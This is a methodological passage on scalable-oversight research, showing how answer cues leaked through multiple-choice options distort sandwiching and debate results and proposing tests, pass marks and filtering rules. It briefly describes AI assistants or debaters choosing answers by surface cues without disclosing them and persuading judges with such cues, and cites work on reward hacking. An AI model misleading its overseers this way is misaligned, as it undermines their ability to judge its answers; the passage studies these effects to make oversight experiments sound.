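Testing models on new, unpublished items shows whether a model infers a question from its choices or remembers it. If a model reconstructs the new questions as often as the old ones, it isn't relying on memory. Without this test, a high match rate on a public question set could be partly due to recall.

### When a matching question needs no expertise

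Even if a model inferred the question first, the item may still be too easy for an oversight experiment. Anyone who thinks of "Which of these is a renewable resource?" can answer it. A match between the inferred question and the original shows that the model solved the original problem, but not that the problem was hard.

Non-experts in these experiments see the stem but lack the knowledge to answer it. If a model infers an expert question from the options and answers it from knowledge, that doesn't threaten the experiment, because non-experts couldn't answer it that way. A cue in the options does threaten the experiment, whether or not the model also inferred the question.

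The Ukrainian judges' exam that Ovcharov studied allows another way of finding the key, which needs expertise but may not involve the question. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the key uses the wording of the civil code, which an expert could recognise.

Ovcharov checked two simpler explanations. No rule based on length or position scored above 30.1% on the whole exam. Searching the full text of Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words scored only 12.8%, mainly because the search seldom singled out one option. On items with four substantive options, it singled one out 26% of the time, and that option was correct in 66% of those cases. Some keys do quote the law, but far too few to explain GPT-5.6's 51.5% on the filtered items. Ovcharov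 concludes that models recognise what is legally plausible. Question inference would also fit these results, because options like these reveal much of the question.

For an oversight experiment, the useful way to sort these routes is by who could follow them:

| How a model finds the key | Is subject knowledge needed? | Could a non-expert who sees the stem do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Length, format or another superficial cue | No | Yes |
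| Odd one out, with a question invented afterwards | Usually little | Often |
| Inferring an easy question and answering it | Little | Yes |
| Inferring an expert question and answering it | Yes | No |
| Recognising a true expert statement | Yes | No |
| Remembering the item from training | No | Only by looking it up |

*BenchMarker* leaves most items in the last five rows unflagged if the model can infer the question. Two of those rows are a problem for an experiment with laypeople. A choices-only test on people from the same population can catch the odd-one-out cases, and their unaided scores on full items can catch the easy questions. An inferred question that matches the real one doesn't prove that the item is sound, so an experimenter who has only model results should look at the item again.

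### Stable rankings and inflated scores

If models relied heavily on the options even when they had the question, making the options uninformative on their own should change which models score highest. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with a contrast set, in which paired items have the same two options but different stems and different keys. One item might ask which material conducts electricity and the other which one insulates, with copper and rubber as the options both times. A solver that ignores the stem and applies a fixed rule to the options' wording picks the same option twice, so it gets one item right in every pair and scores 50%.

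Writing such pairs by hand is laborious, so Balepur and Rudinger found them in six existing question sets with 7,611 items. They linked two items when each item's key meant the same as one of the other's distractors, judging this by how similar the answers' numerical representations were. They then chose the largest set of links that used no item twice, which gave 410 pairs, or 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared the distractors of 50 questions with randomly chosen ones, and all three found the study's distractors more plausible.

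Twelve models ranked in almost the same order on the contrast set as on the original items. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that four pairs swapped places, assuming no ties. This is good evidence that no model ranked high mainly by reading the options.

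The contrast set provides less evidence about the items that are easiest to guess. CommonsenseQA and QASC, the two sets at the bottom of the *BenchMarker* table, supplied 662 of the 820 questions. PIQA, which is at the top, supplied four, so the contrast set can't show how much models rely on cues in PIQA when they have the stem.

More importantly, a ranking can be right while every score is too high. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gets a share g of the others right by guessing. Its score is

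$$s=k+(1-k)g.$$

| Share known (k) | Score with blind guessing (g = 25%) | Score with cues (g = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 80% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the cues add 15 points to the weakest model's score and 10 to the strongest's, which narrows the gap between them from 15 points to 10. If stronger models are better at using cues, the cues are even less likely to change the ranking. Balepur and Rudinger did find that models with higher ordinary scores tended to do better when given only the options.

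*BenchMarker* also shows how little a stable ranking can reveal. Removing the flagged items left the order of ten models unchanged, but so did removing the same number of items at random. Chandak and colleagues point out that a flawed test may rank models correctly without measuring their abilities on an absolute scale. In their own comparison, however, several models changed rank when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

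Oversight experiments depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a high tau can't replace a choices-only baseline. A contrast set can provide more direct evidence if the experimenter counts the pairs in which a model gets both items right. A solver that applies a fixed rule to the options never gets both right, blind guessing gets both right in 25% of pairs, and a solver that knows every answer gets both right in all of them.

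### When a choices-only test finds nothing

A score at chance can mislead too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still be trivial to solve by the wrong means. They altered the SNLI inference data by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that each combination stood for a label:

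| Code word in the premise | With B in the hypothesis | With D in the hypothesis | With F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | open | false |
| C | false | true | open |
| E | open | false | true |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

Real data can contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first classifier got wrong. In one case the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". Children near a camera were usually smiling in the training data, so the classifier correctly chose "false". It is debatable whether this is an artifact,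 since people do tend to smile for cameras, but the classifier was given only one word of the premise.

In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is a clue that depends on the stem, such as a final "an" when only one option starts with a vowel sound. A word that appears in both the stem and the key can also give the answer away. *BenchMarker*'s list of writing errors includes an item that mentions returning to work in the morning and has "leave work" as its key.

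An experimenter can look for such cues by scoring a rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the stem. The experimenter can also apply Feng and colleagues' method by training one probe on the options alone and another on the options plus the last noun of the stem, then comparing them on held-out items. The noun may narrow down the topic for a model that knows the subject, so a gain from adding it isn't necessarily a flaw. If a layperson given the same noun also improves, the experiment's participants could use the cue.

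## How leaked answers distort sandwiching and debate results

Sandwiching and debate experiments try to measure how much a technique helps people who don't know the answer. If some answers can be guessed from the options alone, the measured benefit can be too small or too large, depending on who notices the cues and whether they have help at the time.

### Gap recovered on a leaky question set

A common summary of these experiments is the gap recovered, the share of the distance between non-experts and experts that the technique closes:

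$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{assisted}-\text{unaided}}{\text{expert}-\text{unaided}}$$

Performance gap recovered is 0 if the help makes no difference and 1 if assisted non-experts do as well as experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to debates about stories, where the expert is a judge who can read the story.

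Suppose that on a clean set the unaided non-expert scores 25%, the assisted non-expert 55% and the expert 85%. Assistance then recovers 30 of the 60 points between the unaided non-expert and the expert, or 0.50 of the gap. The table shows what happens if 20% of the items leak and the other 80% are unchanged.

| Who gets the leaked items right | Unaided | Assisted | Expert | Raw gain (points) | Gap recovered |
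|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No items leak) | 25% | 55% | 85% | 30 | 0.50 |
| All three, always | 40% | 64% | 88% | 24 | 0.50 |
| Unaided person half the time, the others always | 30% | 64% | 88% | 34 | 0.59 |
| Both non-experts half the time, expert always | 30% | 54% | 88% | 24 | 0.41 |
| Assisted person three-quarters of the time, the others always | 40% | 59% | 88% | 19 | 0.40 |

When everyone gets the leaked items right, the raw gain falls by a fifth but the gap recovered doesn't change, because the leak shrinks both differences by the same proportion. Call the leak share λ, the three accuracies on clean items u, a and e, and those on leaked items u′, a′ and e′. Then

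$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{(1-\lambda)(a-u)+\lambda(a'-u')}{(1-\lambda)(e-u)+\lambda(e'-u')}.$$

If u′, a′ and e′ are equal, the second terms vanish and the factor 1 − λ cancels. The bias in the gap recovered therefore comes from unequal use of the cues. A question set with many leaks that everyone spots can bias this figure less than a set with a few leaks that only some people spot.

Assisted participants are likely to use the cues more than unassisted ones. They usually spend longer on each item, so they have more time to notice that one option is far more detailed than the rest. Their assistant may also pick an option because of a cue and then justify it with facts, which looks like expertise to the participant. Both effects push the result towards the third row. In the last row, a persuasive debater talks the judge out of following the cue.

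### What a leak could do to the first sandwiching result

Bowman and colleagues kept all four options. On MMLU, their participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model's help. The published estimate for experts is 90%, so participants recovered 0.55 of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score. They also used QuALITY, a reading test on long texts, and gave people only five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. Scores rose from 48.6% to 76.8% with the model's help, against 93.5% for experts, so participants recovered 0.63 of the gap.

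Nobody knows how many of their MMLU items leaked, but working the formula backwards shows how much it might matter. Suppose 20% did, and that the assisted participants and the experts got all of those right while the unaided participants got half. The scores on the clean items would be 59% for the unaided participants, 69% for the assisted participants and 87.5% for the experts, and the gap recovered on them would be 0.36 instead of 0.55. If the unaided participants had also got all the leaked items right, it would still be 0.55. The model's help looks useful in either case, but how useful depends on how many leaked items the unaided participants got right, which the experiment didn't measure.

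Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could have learned what correct answers tend to look like. They did all the assisted questions first, so anything they learned would have helped them more on the unaided questions and made the model's help look smaller. They probably learned little, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

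Participants found it useful to ask the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time. A model can sometimes reject an option because it contains a word like "never", regardless of the question, so this strategy may have given assisted participants access to cues they would have missed alone.

### Debates about a text that the judge can't read

Most debate experiments with human judges use QuALITY and keep two options, one for each side. In the earliest, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations that hired writers had chosen to support each option, and some saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments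 didn't help further. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who had the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2%.

Leaks probably don't explain these null results. If everyone uses the cues equally, a leak share of 20% reduces a 10-point benefit to 8 points. Leaks could hide the benefit completely only if the arguments drew judges away from cues they would otherwise have followed. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that judges who can search the story themselves don't gain much from reading an argument for a wrong answer.

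Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. They didn't test judges unaided, but the judges' opening probabilities were mostly close to 50%, which suggests a baseline near chance. With a 50% baseline and the team's estimated ceiling of 92.5%, debate recovered 0.80 of the gap between them. If the judges could really have scored 60% unaided, that figure would be 0.74, so the uncertainty about the baseline doesn't matter much here.

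The team's instructions did give judges a reason to think like test-takers, though. The team explained how the questions were created and asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges also learned the correct answer after each debate. A judge who notices over a few months that correct answers in this set tend to be more specific than wrong ones can use that in the next debate, and debaters can appeal to it too.

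The 60% figure comes from Khan and colleagues, who had human judges answer 24 questions without reading a debate. On a separate set of 47 questions, human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges averaged 48% without a debate and 76% with one.

The judges in this baseline, which is sometimes described as "naive", saw the question as well as the two options, so it is not a choices-only test. Their extra 10 points over chance could come from cues in the options, a sense of how science-fiction plots tend to go, or both, and could also be partly luck. With 480 answers to 24 questions, the standard error is about five points if people and items vary as much as in the earlier worked example for human tests. Removing the question as well would probably have brought the score closer to 50%.

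The human result hardly depends on this baseline because the assisted judges score so close to the experts. With an expert score of 89%, which Khan and colleagues took from QuALITY's creators, the gap recovered is 0.97 whether the unaided judges score 60% or 50%. The expert score matters more, since using Michael and colleagues' ceiling of 92.5% lowers the gap recovered to 0.86.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is also fairly robust to leaked answers. Judges see the same options in both, so a cue in the options should help them in both. If judges use the cue equally, the difference between the two would shrink but not reverse. Debate could still gain an unfair advantage if judges notice differences in wording more easily when two debaters quote and defend their options side by side.

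### Expert questions with nothing hidden

Cues in the options are a bigger concern when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate between models on nine tasks, including MMLU and GPQA, with models as judges. They sampled 128 questions per task and reduced each multiple-choice item to the correct answer and one random wrong answer. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with the judge answering the question directly, debate had a clear advantage only on reading tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it had a small advantage or none.

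In early work, Khan and colleagues found that Claude 2 did no better on MMLU when it judged debates between GPT-4 models than when it answered alone. They also tried GPQA and found, anecdotally, that the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

If the options in many of these items leak the answer, the unaided judge's accuracy starts too high and debate has less room to improve it. This may explain some of the weak results, but probably not most. A model judge that already knows the answer to an MMLU question also leaves little room for improvement, and Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored above 70% without help on all the sets they had tried before GPQA. Separating leakage from prior knowledge would require running the judge on the same pairs of options without the question, which neither team did.

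### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments avoid ordinary multiple-choice items. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Among those with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses pairs of rival statements about little-known technologies. The judges chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. There is no separate question to remove, so the first choice is the closest this design comes to a choices-only test. However, a judge could choose correctly at that stage either by knowing the facts or by noticing that the true statement was worded more carefully, and the design can't separate the two.

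The researchers balanced the sample so that about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. This lowers the average starting score, so the debate group's 41.3% doesn't show that the statements were free of cues. The consultancy group started higher, at 51.3%, and finished at 48.8%. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a standard error of roughly eight. So there is decent evidence that debate changed people's minds for the better, but weaker evidence that it left them better informed than consultancy did.

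This before-and-after design has an advantage over a separate unaided group, because each judge sees the same pair of statements both times, so a cue the judge noticed at the start affects both scores. A second look at the statements could itself help, but judges in the consultancy group also got one and didn't improve.

In the same study, five proprietary models acting as judges, with no instructions about what to believe, were already right 85% to 93% of the time before reading the debate. Only one of them, GPT-5.2, improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If part of Gemma's initial score came from cues in the wording, the debate may have distracted it from them, but the model may also have been unable to follow the arguments.

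Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the list of options. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no difference for the other two. Macro-F1 averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a similar sequence of solution, critique, rebuttal and verdict.

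A single proposed solution can still leak whether it is correct, for instance if wrong programs tend to be shorter or to lack comments. The equivalent of a choices-only test would be to show the judge the solution without the problem and see whether it can tell if the solution is correct.

The table collects the experiments with their baselines. None of those that used ordinary multiple-choice items tested the options alone.

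| Study | Questions | Options | Unaided baseline | Main result | Options alone tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | MMLU; QuALITY with five minutes to read | 4 | 57.2%; 48.6% | 75.4%; 76.8% with a model's help | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | QuALITY with 90 seconds to read | 2 | 68.0%* | 73.3%* with quotations, 71.7%* with arguments too | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | QuALITY with limited reading time | 2 | 74.8%, with quotations | 72.2% with arguments | No |
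| Michael and colleagues | QuALITY without the story | 2 | Opening probabilities only | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy | No |
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY without the story | 2 | People 60%, models 48% | People 88%, models 76% with debate | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine tasks, including MMLU and GPQA | 2 | Judge model answers directly | Debate beats consultancy, with mixed results against the baseline | No |
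| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Claims about COVID-19 | True or false | 64.2% (mainstream beliefs) | 71.1% with debate | No question to remove |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Statements about technology | 2 | People 41.3% | People 57.6% with debate | No question to remove |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and logic problems | One solution to accept or reject | Judge sees the problem and solution | Debate beats consultancy for three of five pairs | No list of options |

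\* For the roughly half of the items whose distractor met both of the study's selection rules.

### What changes when a debate keeps only two options

Cutting four options to two raises the chance level from 25% to 50%, so the same leak produces a smaller gain over chance. If 20% of the items give the answer away and people guess on the rest, they score 40% with four options (15 points above chance) and 60% with two (10 points above chance).

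Cutting the options to two also changes which cues are available. Neither option can be the odd one out, and the convergence rule can't separate them. Length, detail and hedging remain as cues, and they may become easier to notice with only one other option to compare.

The choice of distractor can matter even more. Take a four-option item with one absurd distractor that anyone can rule out. A person who sees only the options is right a third of the time. Now keep one distractor at random, as Kenton and colleagues did. In a third of cases it will be the absurd one, and the person will always be right. In the other two-thirds they have to guess. Their expected score is

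$$\frac{1}{3}\times 1+\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The lead over chance has grown from 8 points to 17. If the experimenter instead keeps the most plausible distractor, the absurd one is gone and the person is back to 50%.

Randomly cutting MMLU-Pro items to the correct answer and one distractor would be especially risky. In a ten-option item inherited from MMLU, GPT-4-Turbo wrote six of the nine distractors, so the remaining distractor would be one of those six two-thirds of the time. A judge who perfectly recognised GPT-4-Turbo's writing would know the answer in those cases and, by guessing in the rest, would score 83% overall without the question. No real judge is that good, but even a modest ability to tell the styles apart would help more with these pairs than with the original ten options.

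Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study shows how much the distractor can affect a real baseline. They kept a distractor if it had fooled most people who had little time to read, or if most people who had read the whole story considered it the best one. With the story alone, workers scored 70.2% on items that met only the first condition and 62.5% on items that met only the second. Adding quotations and arguments raised these scores by 1.0 and 5.2 points, respectively. The researchers had no convincing explanation for the difference, but a reader could easily mistake a change of distractor for a change in how well debate works.

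Choosing the most tempting distractor can also distort results, because unaided people may be drawn to it and score below 50%. Any help that makes them doubt it will then look very effective. The unaided scores of 60% and 48% in Khan and colleagues' study suggest that this wasn't a large problem there.

A weak distractor also distorts the debate itself. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to a wrong answer often conceded or admitted errors, especially on sets like MMLU where a wrong answer is hard to defend. A judge who sees one side give up doesn't need to understand the question to choose the right answer. This cue exists only in the assisted condition, so it directly inflates the gap recovered, as in the third row of the first table.

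Leaked answers may have affected Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when the model argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. In debates, response times could also have revealed the answer because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the team showed judges the speeches only after both sides had submitted them.

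So a choices-only score on the original four or ten options can't replace a score on the pairs. The experimenter has to run the test on exactly the options the judge will see.

### Whose cues matter

When a strong model infers the missing question from the answer choices, this may be harmless in a capability test, and human judges can't do the same. So a 50% score from GPT-5.6 without the questions isn't enough alone to cast doubt on a debate experiment. A cue that raises the judges' score from 50% to 60% is a reason for doubt, even if 60% would be unremarkable for a model.

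The most important choices-only test uses the same kind of judge as the experiment and the same pairs of options. When the judges are human, a model's choices-only score is at best a quick way to find items to check first.

A strong model's ability to use cues still matters in these experiments because the debaters and assistants are usually strong models. A debater may tell the judge that its answer is the only complete one, or that the rival answer is suspiciously absolute, which brings a cue the judge would never have spotted into the argument. An assistant can choose the key because of its wording without mentioning the cue, so the participant sees only a confident explanation.

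One way to check for this is to run the assisted condition without the stem. Participants see the options, can talk to the assistant, and try to pick the correct answer. If they do much better than people who have only the options, the assistant is adding something that doesn't depend on having the question. It could be inferring the question and answering it from knowledge, which would be harmless here because it has the real question in the main experiment. So researchers should read the transcripts, or rerun the condition with the suspected cue edited out, before attributing a high score to the options.

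### When the judge is a model

The distinction between harmless inference and harmful cues is harder to apply to model judges, since they may use both. Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges, as did Elasky and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues used them for most of their development work. A capable judge might answer expert questions from its training knowledge but also pick the longer option when unsure, and its choices-only score would reflect both.

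Leaked answers matter even when a model judge uses the choices to infer an expert question and then answers it. Such a judge could also answer the question when it sees it, so it isn't a non-expert, and the experiment has lost the knowledge gap that debate was supposed to bridge. The judge's unaided score on full items helps reveal this. A judge with a high unaided score and a choices-only score at chance probably knows the material. If both scores are high, the experimenter can't tell from them whether the problem is too much knowledge or too many cues, but either is a reason to doubt that the set suits this judge.

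When the judge is a model, the choices-only baseline should be run on that same model, with the same reasoning setting and the same pairs of options. A stronger model may find cues that the judge would miss, which makes the set look worse than it is for this experiment, and a weaker one may miss cues that the judge uses. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were lower in quality, so a judge that is poor at inferring questions from the options may still be sensitive to length.

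A judge trained on debates from the same question set may have learned what correct answers there tend to look like, so a prompted baseline isn't enough. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates. Training it to output only the correct letter improved its accuracy, while training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. They suggest that models are bad at deliberating and that imitating human reasoning gets in the way of learning to do it. But training on the letters alone would also improve accuracy if the judge learned a shortcut from the options. Four solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, and that gain could also reflect a shortcut. Running the trained judge on unseen answer pairs, without the question or the debate, would show how much of its improvement could have come from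 the options.

A more direct test is to edit a suspected cue out of the options and repeat both the unaided and the assisted conditions. Suppose the gap recovered falls from 0.59 to 0.50 when the options are made equally long. If the edit didn't make the questions harder in some other way, the judge was using length more with help than without it, so the original figure overstated how much debate helped.

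## Setting a pass mark and filtering questions

An experimenter can avoid much of this distortion by testing the question set before recruiting anyone. A gate is a test that a set must pass before it goes into an experiment. Oversight researchers have not agreed on a gate, so the five steps in the table are only a recommendation.

| Step | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the keys | Finds items that count a right answer as wrong | Model calls on full items, then expert time |
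| 2. Score one-rule baselines | Shows whether a visible cue such as length works | Minutes, with no model |
| 3. Run a prompted probe | Finds cues that take knowledge or a comparison of options | One model call per item and option order |
| 4. Train a probe | Finds the habits of this set's writers | Under an hour on one GPU for a few thousand items |
| 5. Test people on a sample | Shows whether the experiment's participants can use the cues | Thousands of paid answers |

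These steps build on published advice. Poliak and colleagues asked for a partial-input baseline with every new dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that designers should also train a probe on their own test items before release. Ovcharov keeps the model that selects items separate from the models that report scores. Balepur and colleagues advise against relying on their automated audit alone, especially without human review.

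The steps go from least to most work, except that the key check comes first because every later score depends on the keys. If picking the longest option already scores far above chance, there is little point in running the later steps until someone has repaired the set. A prompted probe on GPQA Diamond with four option orders takes about 800 calls. Ovcharov's eight orders on nearly 12,000 items took about 96,000 calls.

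Brown and colleagues' results are another reason to run both kinds of probe. Their questions are about images and videos, and their probe is given the question and options without the image or video. Without training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on two benchmarks, 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar. Cross-validated training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. On a third benchmark, MMMU, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably using its existing knowledge. Training took 36 minutes for 5,130 VSI-Bench questions on one high-end GPU.

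If the judges in the planned experiment are models, step 5 uses the judge model instead of people and costs very little.

### Checking the keys

A wrong answer key lowers the scores of experts and of anyone who works out the true answer from the options. In a debate experiment, it also assigns the true answer to the supposedly dishonest debater, so a judge who believes the truth is marked wrong.

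MMLU has many wrong keys. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found errors ranging from simple parsing mistakes to unclear questions, and 57% of the virology questions they analysed had errors. They re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand to make MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset. Few experimenters can afford to do this for a whole benchmark. Stanford AI Lab calls manual checking prohibitively expensive for sets like MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions in 57 fields.

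Models can narrow the search for wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU items to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. One item is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall, but all the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

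So unanimous disagreement is a very good sign of a wrong key, at least on MMLU, but it misses most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 items, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those. With the 29 new errors Yue and Vance found, at least 114 keys were wrong, or about 2% of the items.

The signal may be less reliable on harder questions, because models can share a knowledge gap or misread a question in the same way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives this warning after checking three suspicious GPQA Diamond items by hand. One probably has a wrong key, one is ambiguous, and the third lists the same distractor twice.

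A looser rule catches more errors but sends more sound items to the reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every item that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice items and none in two other exams. The remaining items with very low scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question.

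*From Small to Large* audited its questions in a way worth copying. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 medical questions without seeing the other models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each of the 136 complaints and rejected 11. Of the remaining complaints, 60 were about the 445 questions on which the leading models had disagreed. Only six of those 60 concerned a wrong or outdated key, while 39 concerned an ambiguous question and 15 a second answer that was just as defensible. Ambiguous questions are also bad for a debate, since both sides may be right.

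Experts can check every answer key in a set of a few hundred items. In a larger set, they can check the items where strong models' answers differ from the key, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because correcting only the first group raises the models' scores and misses any errors the models share. Even if 100 randomly sampled keys are all right, the true error rate among the items outside the first group could still be about 3%.

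### Leak share

Choices-only accuracies are hard to compare across sets with different numbers of options. The leak share corrects for this:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

The formula assumes that there are only two kinds of item. On leaked items, which make up a share λ of the set, the guesser always finds the key. On the others the options reveal nothing and the guesser is right at the chance rate. Accuracy is then λ + (1 − λ) × chance, and solving for λ gives the formula. Applied to the trained probe of Chandak and colleagues, it gives:

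| Question set | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Leak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

Using 11% as the chance level for the last two changes the result by at most one percentage point. Like accuracy, the leak share depends on the guesser. GPT-5 Mini's 49.2% accuracy on MMLU gives a leak share of 32%.

Real items don't divide neatly into those that leak completely and those that don't leak at all. If every item in a four-option set has one absurd distractor and no other cue, a guesser scores 33% and the leak share is 11%, although no item reveals its key. Cues can also mislead, which lowers the leak share. Ovcharov showed each item of the Ukrainian judges' exam to Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight random orders, without the stem. Haiku chose the key every time on 11.8% of the items and never on 29.3%. A blind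 guesser would miss all eight times on only 10% of them, so the wording of many items led Haiku to a distractor. Its overall accuracy of 38.3% gives a leak share of 18%, which combines strong leaks, weak ones and misleading cues. The set is therefore as guessable as one in which 18% of the items leak completely and the rest have no cues.

### Why "not significantly above chance" is a poor pass mark

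The obvious pass mark is a choices-only score that doesn't differ significantly from chance. Its flaw is that small sets pass easily. An upper confidence limit on the leak share shows how large a leak the data still allow. With n items, an observed accuracy a and a chance level c, the one-sided 95% limit is approximately

$$\lambda_{\text{upper}}=\frac{a+1.645\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}-c}{1-c}.$$

A guesser who scores 25% on the 198 items of GPQA Diamond is exactly at chance. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the upper limit on accuracy is 30.1% and the upper limit on the leak share is about 7%. If the true leak share were 10%, the set would still pass a significance test roughly a quarter of the time.

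Smaller sets do much worse. On 50 items, a guesser who gets 17 right (34%) isn't significantly above chance at the usual 5% level, but the leak share could be as high as 27%. An experimenter who wants to pass such a test has a reason to use fewer items, when the test should encourage using more.

### Tying the limit to the experiment

The smaller the effect an experiment has to detect, the less leakage it can tolerate. In the worst case, participants with help find the key on every leaked item, while unaided participants guess blindly on those items. A technique with no other effect would then appear to raise accuracy by λ(1 − c), the choices-only accuracy minus chance. If the help instead distracts people from cues they would have used, the measured gain can shrink by the same amount.

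This suggests that the upper limit on choices-only accuracy should exceed chance by no more than a quarter of the smallest gain the experiment has to detect. The fraction is a judgement call, and a more cautious experimenter could use a tenth. The table shows how many items a probe needs to meet the limit if it scores exactly at chance.

| Smallest gain to detect (points) | Highest upper limit above chance (points) | Items needed, four options | Items needed, two options |
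|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | about 810 | about 1,080 |
| 20 | 5 | about 200 | about 270 |
| 30 | 7.5 | about 90 | about 120 |

At these sizes, even a perfectly clean set would fail about half the time, because half of all blind guessers score above chance. It would need about 2.3 times as many items to have an 80% chance of passing.

By this rule, GPQA Diamond is large enough for an experiment only if researchers expect help to add at least 20 points and the probe scores no better than chance. It is far too small for a comparison such as debate against consultancy, where the difference in studies with human judges was about 10 points.

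A test on people can meet a strict limit with fewer items, because many people answer each item and their lucky guesses average out. In the earlier example with 80 people and a fixed set of 100 items, the standard error was 1.1 points, so a score at chance would have an upper limit only 1.8 points above chance.

The pass mark should apply to whoever will act as the judge, so a question set can still be suitable for human judges when only a strong model exceeds the mark.

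### Dropping the items that leak

When a set fails, the quickest remedy is to drop the items that a probe can guess. Suppose 80 of 400 four-option items leak, and a probe answers all 80 correctly and guesses at random on the rest. It will also get about 80 of the 320 clean items right. Dropping every item it got right removes about 160 items. About half of those are clean, but the probe's answers don't show which ones.

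Removing an item only when several probes all answer it correctly protects the clean items. Three probes that guess independently will all be correct on one clean item in 64, so this unanimous rule would remove only about five of them. But real probes miss some leaks, and the rule keeps many of the leaky items that even one probe missed. The next table assumes that each of three probes spots a leak 80% of the time, independently of the others, and guesses when it doesn't.

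| Drop an item if the key was picked by | Leaked items dropped (of 80) | Clean items dropped (of 320) | Leaked share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, used alone | 68 | 80 | 5% |
| At least two of three probes | 75 | 50 | 2% |
| All three probes | 49 | 5 | 9% |

The two-out-of-three rule is better than a single probe in every column. The unanimous rule makes sense only when items are scarce and some leakage is tolerable.

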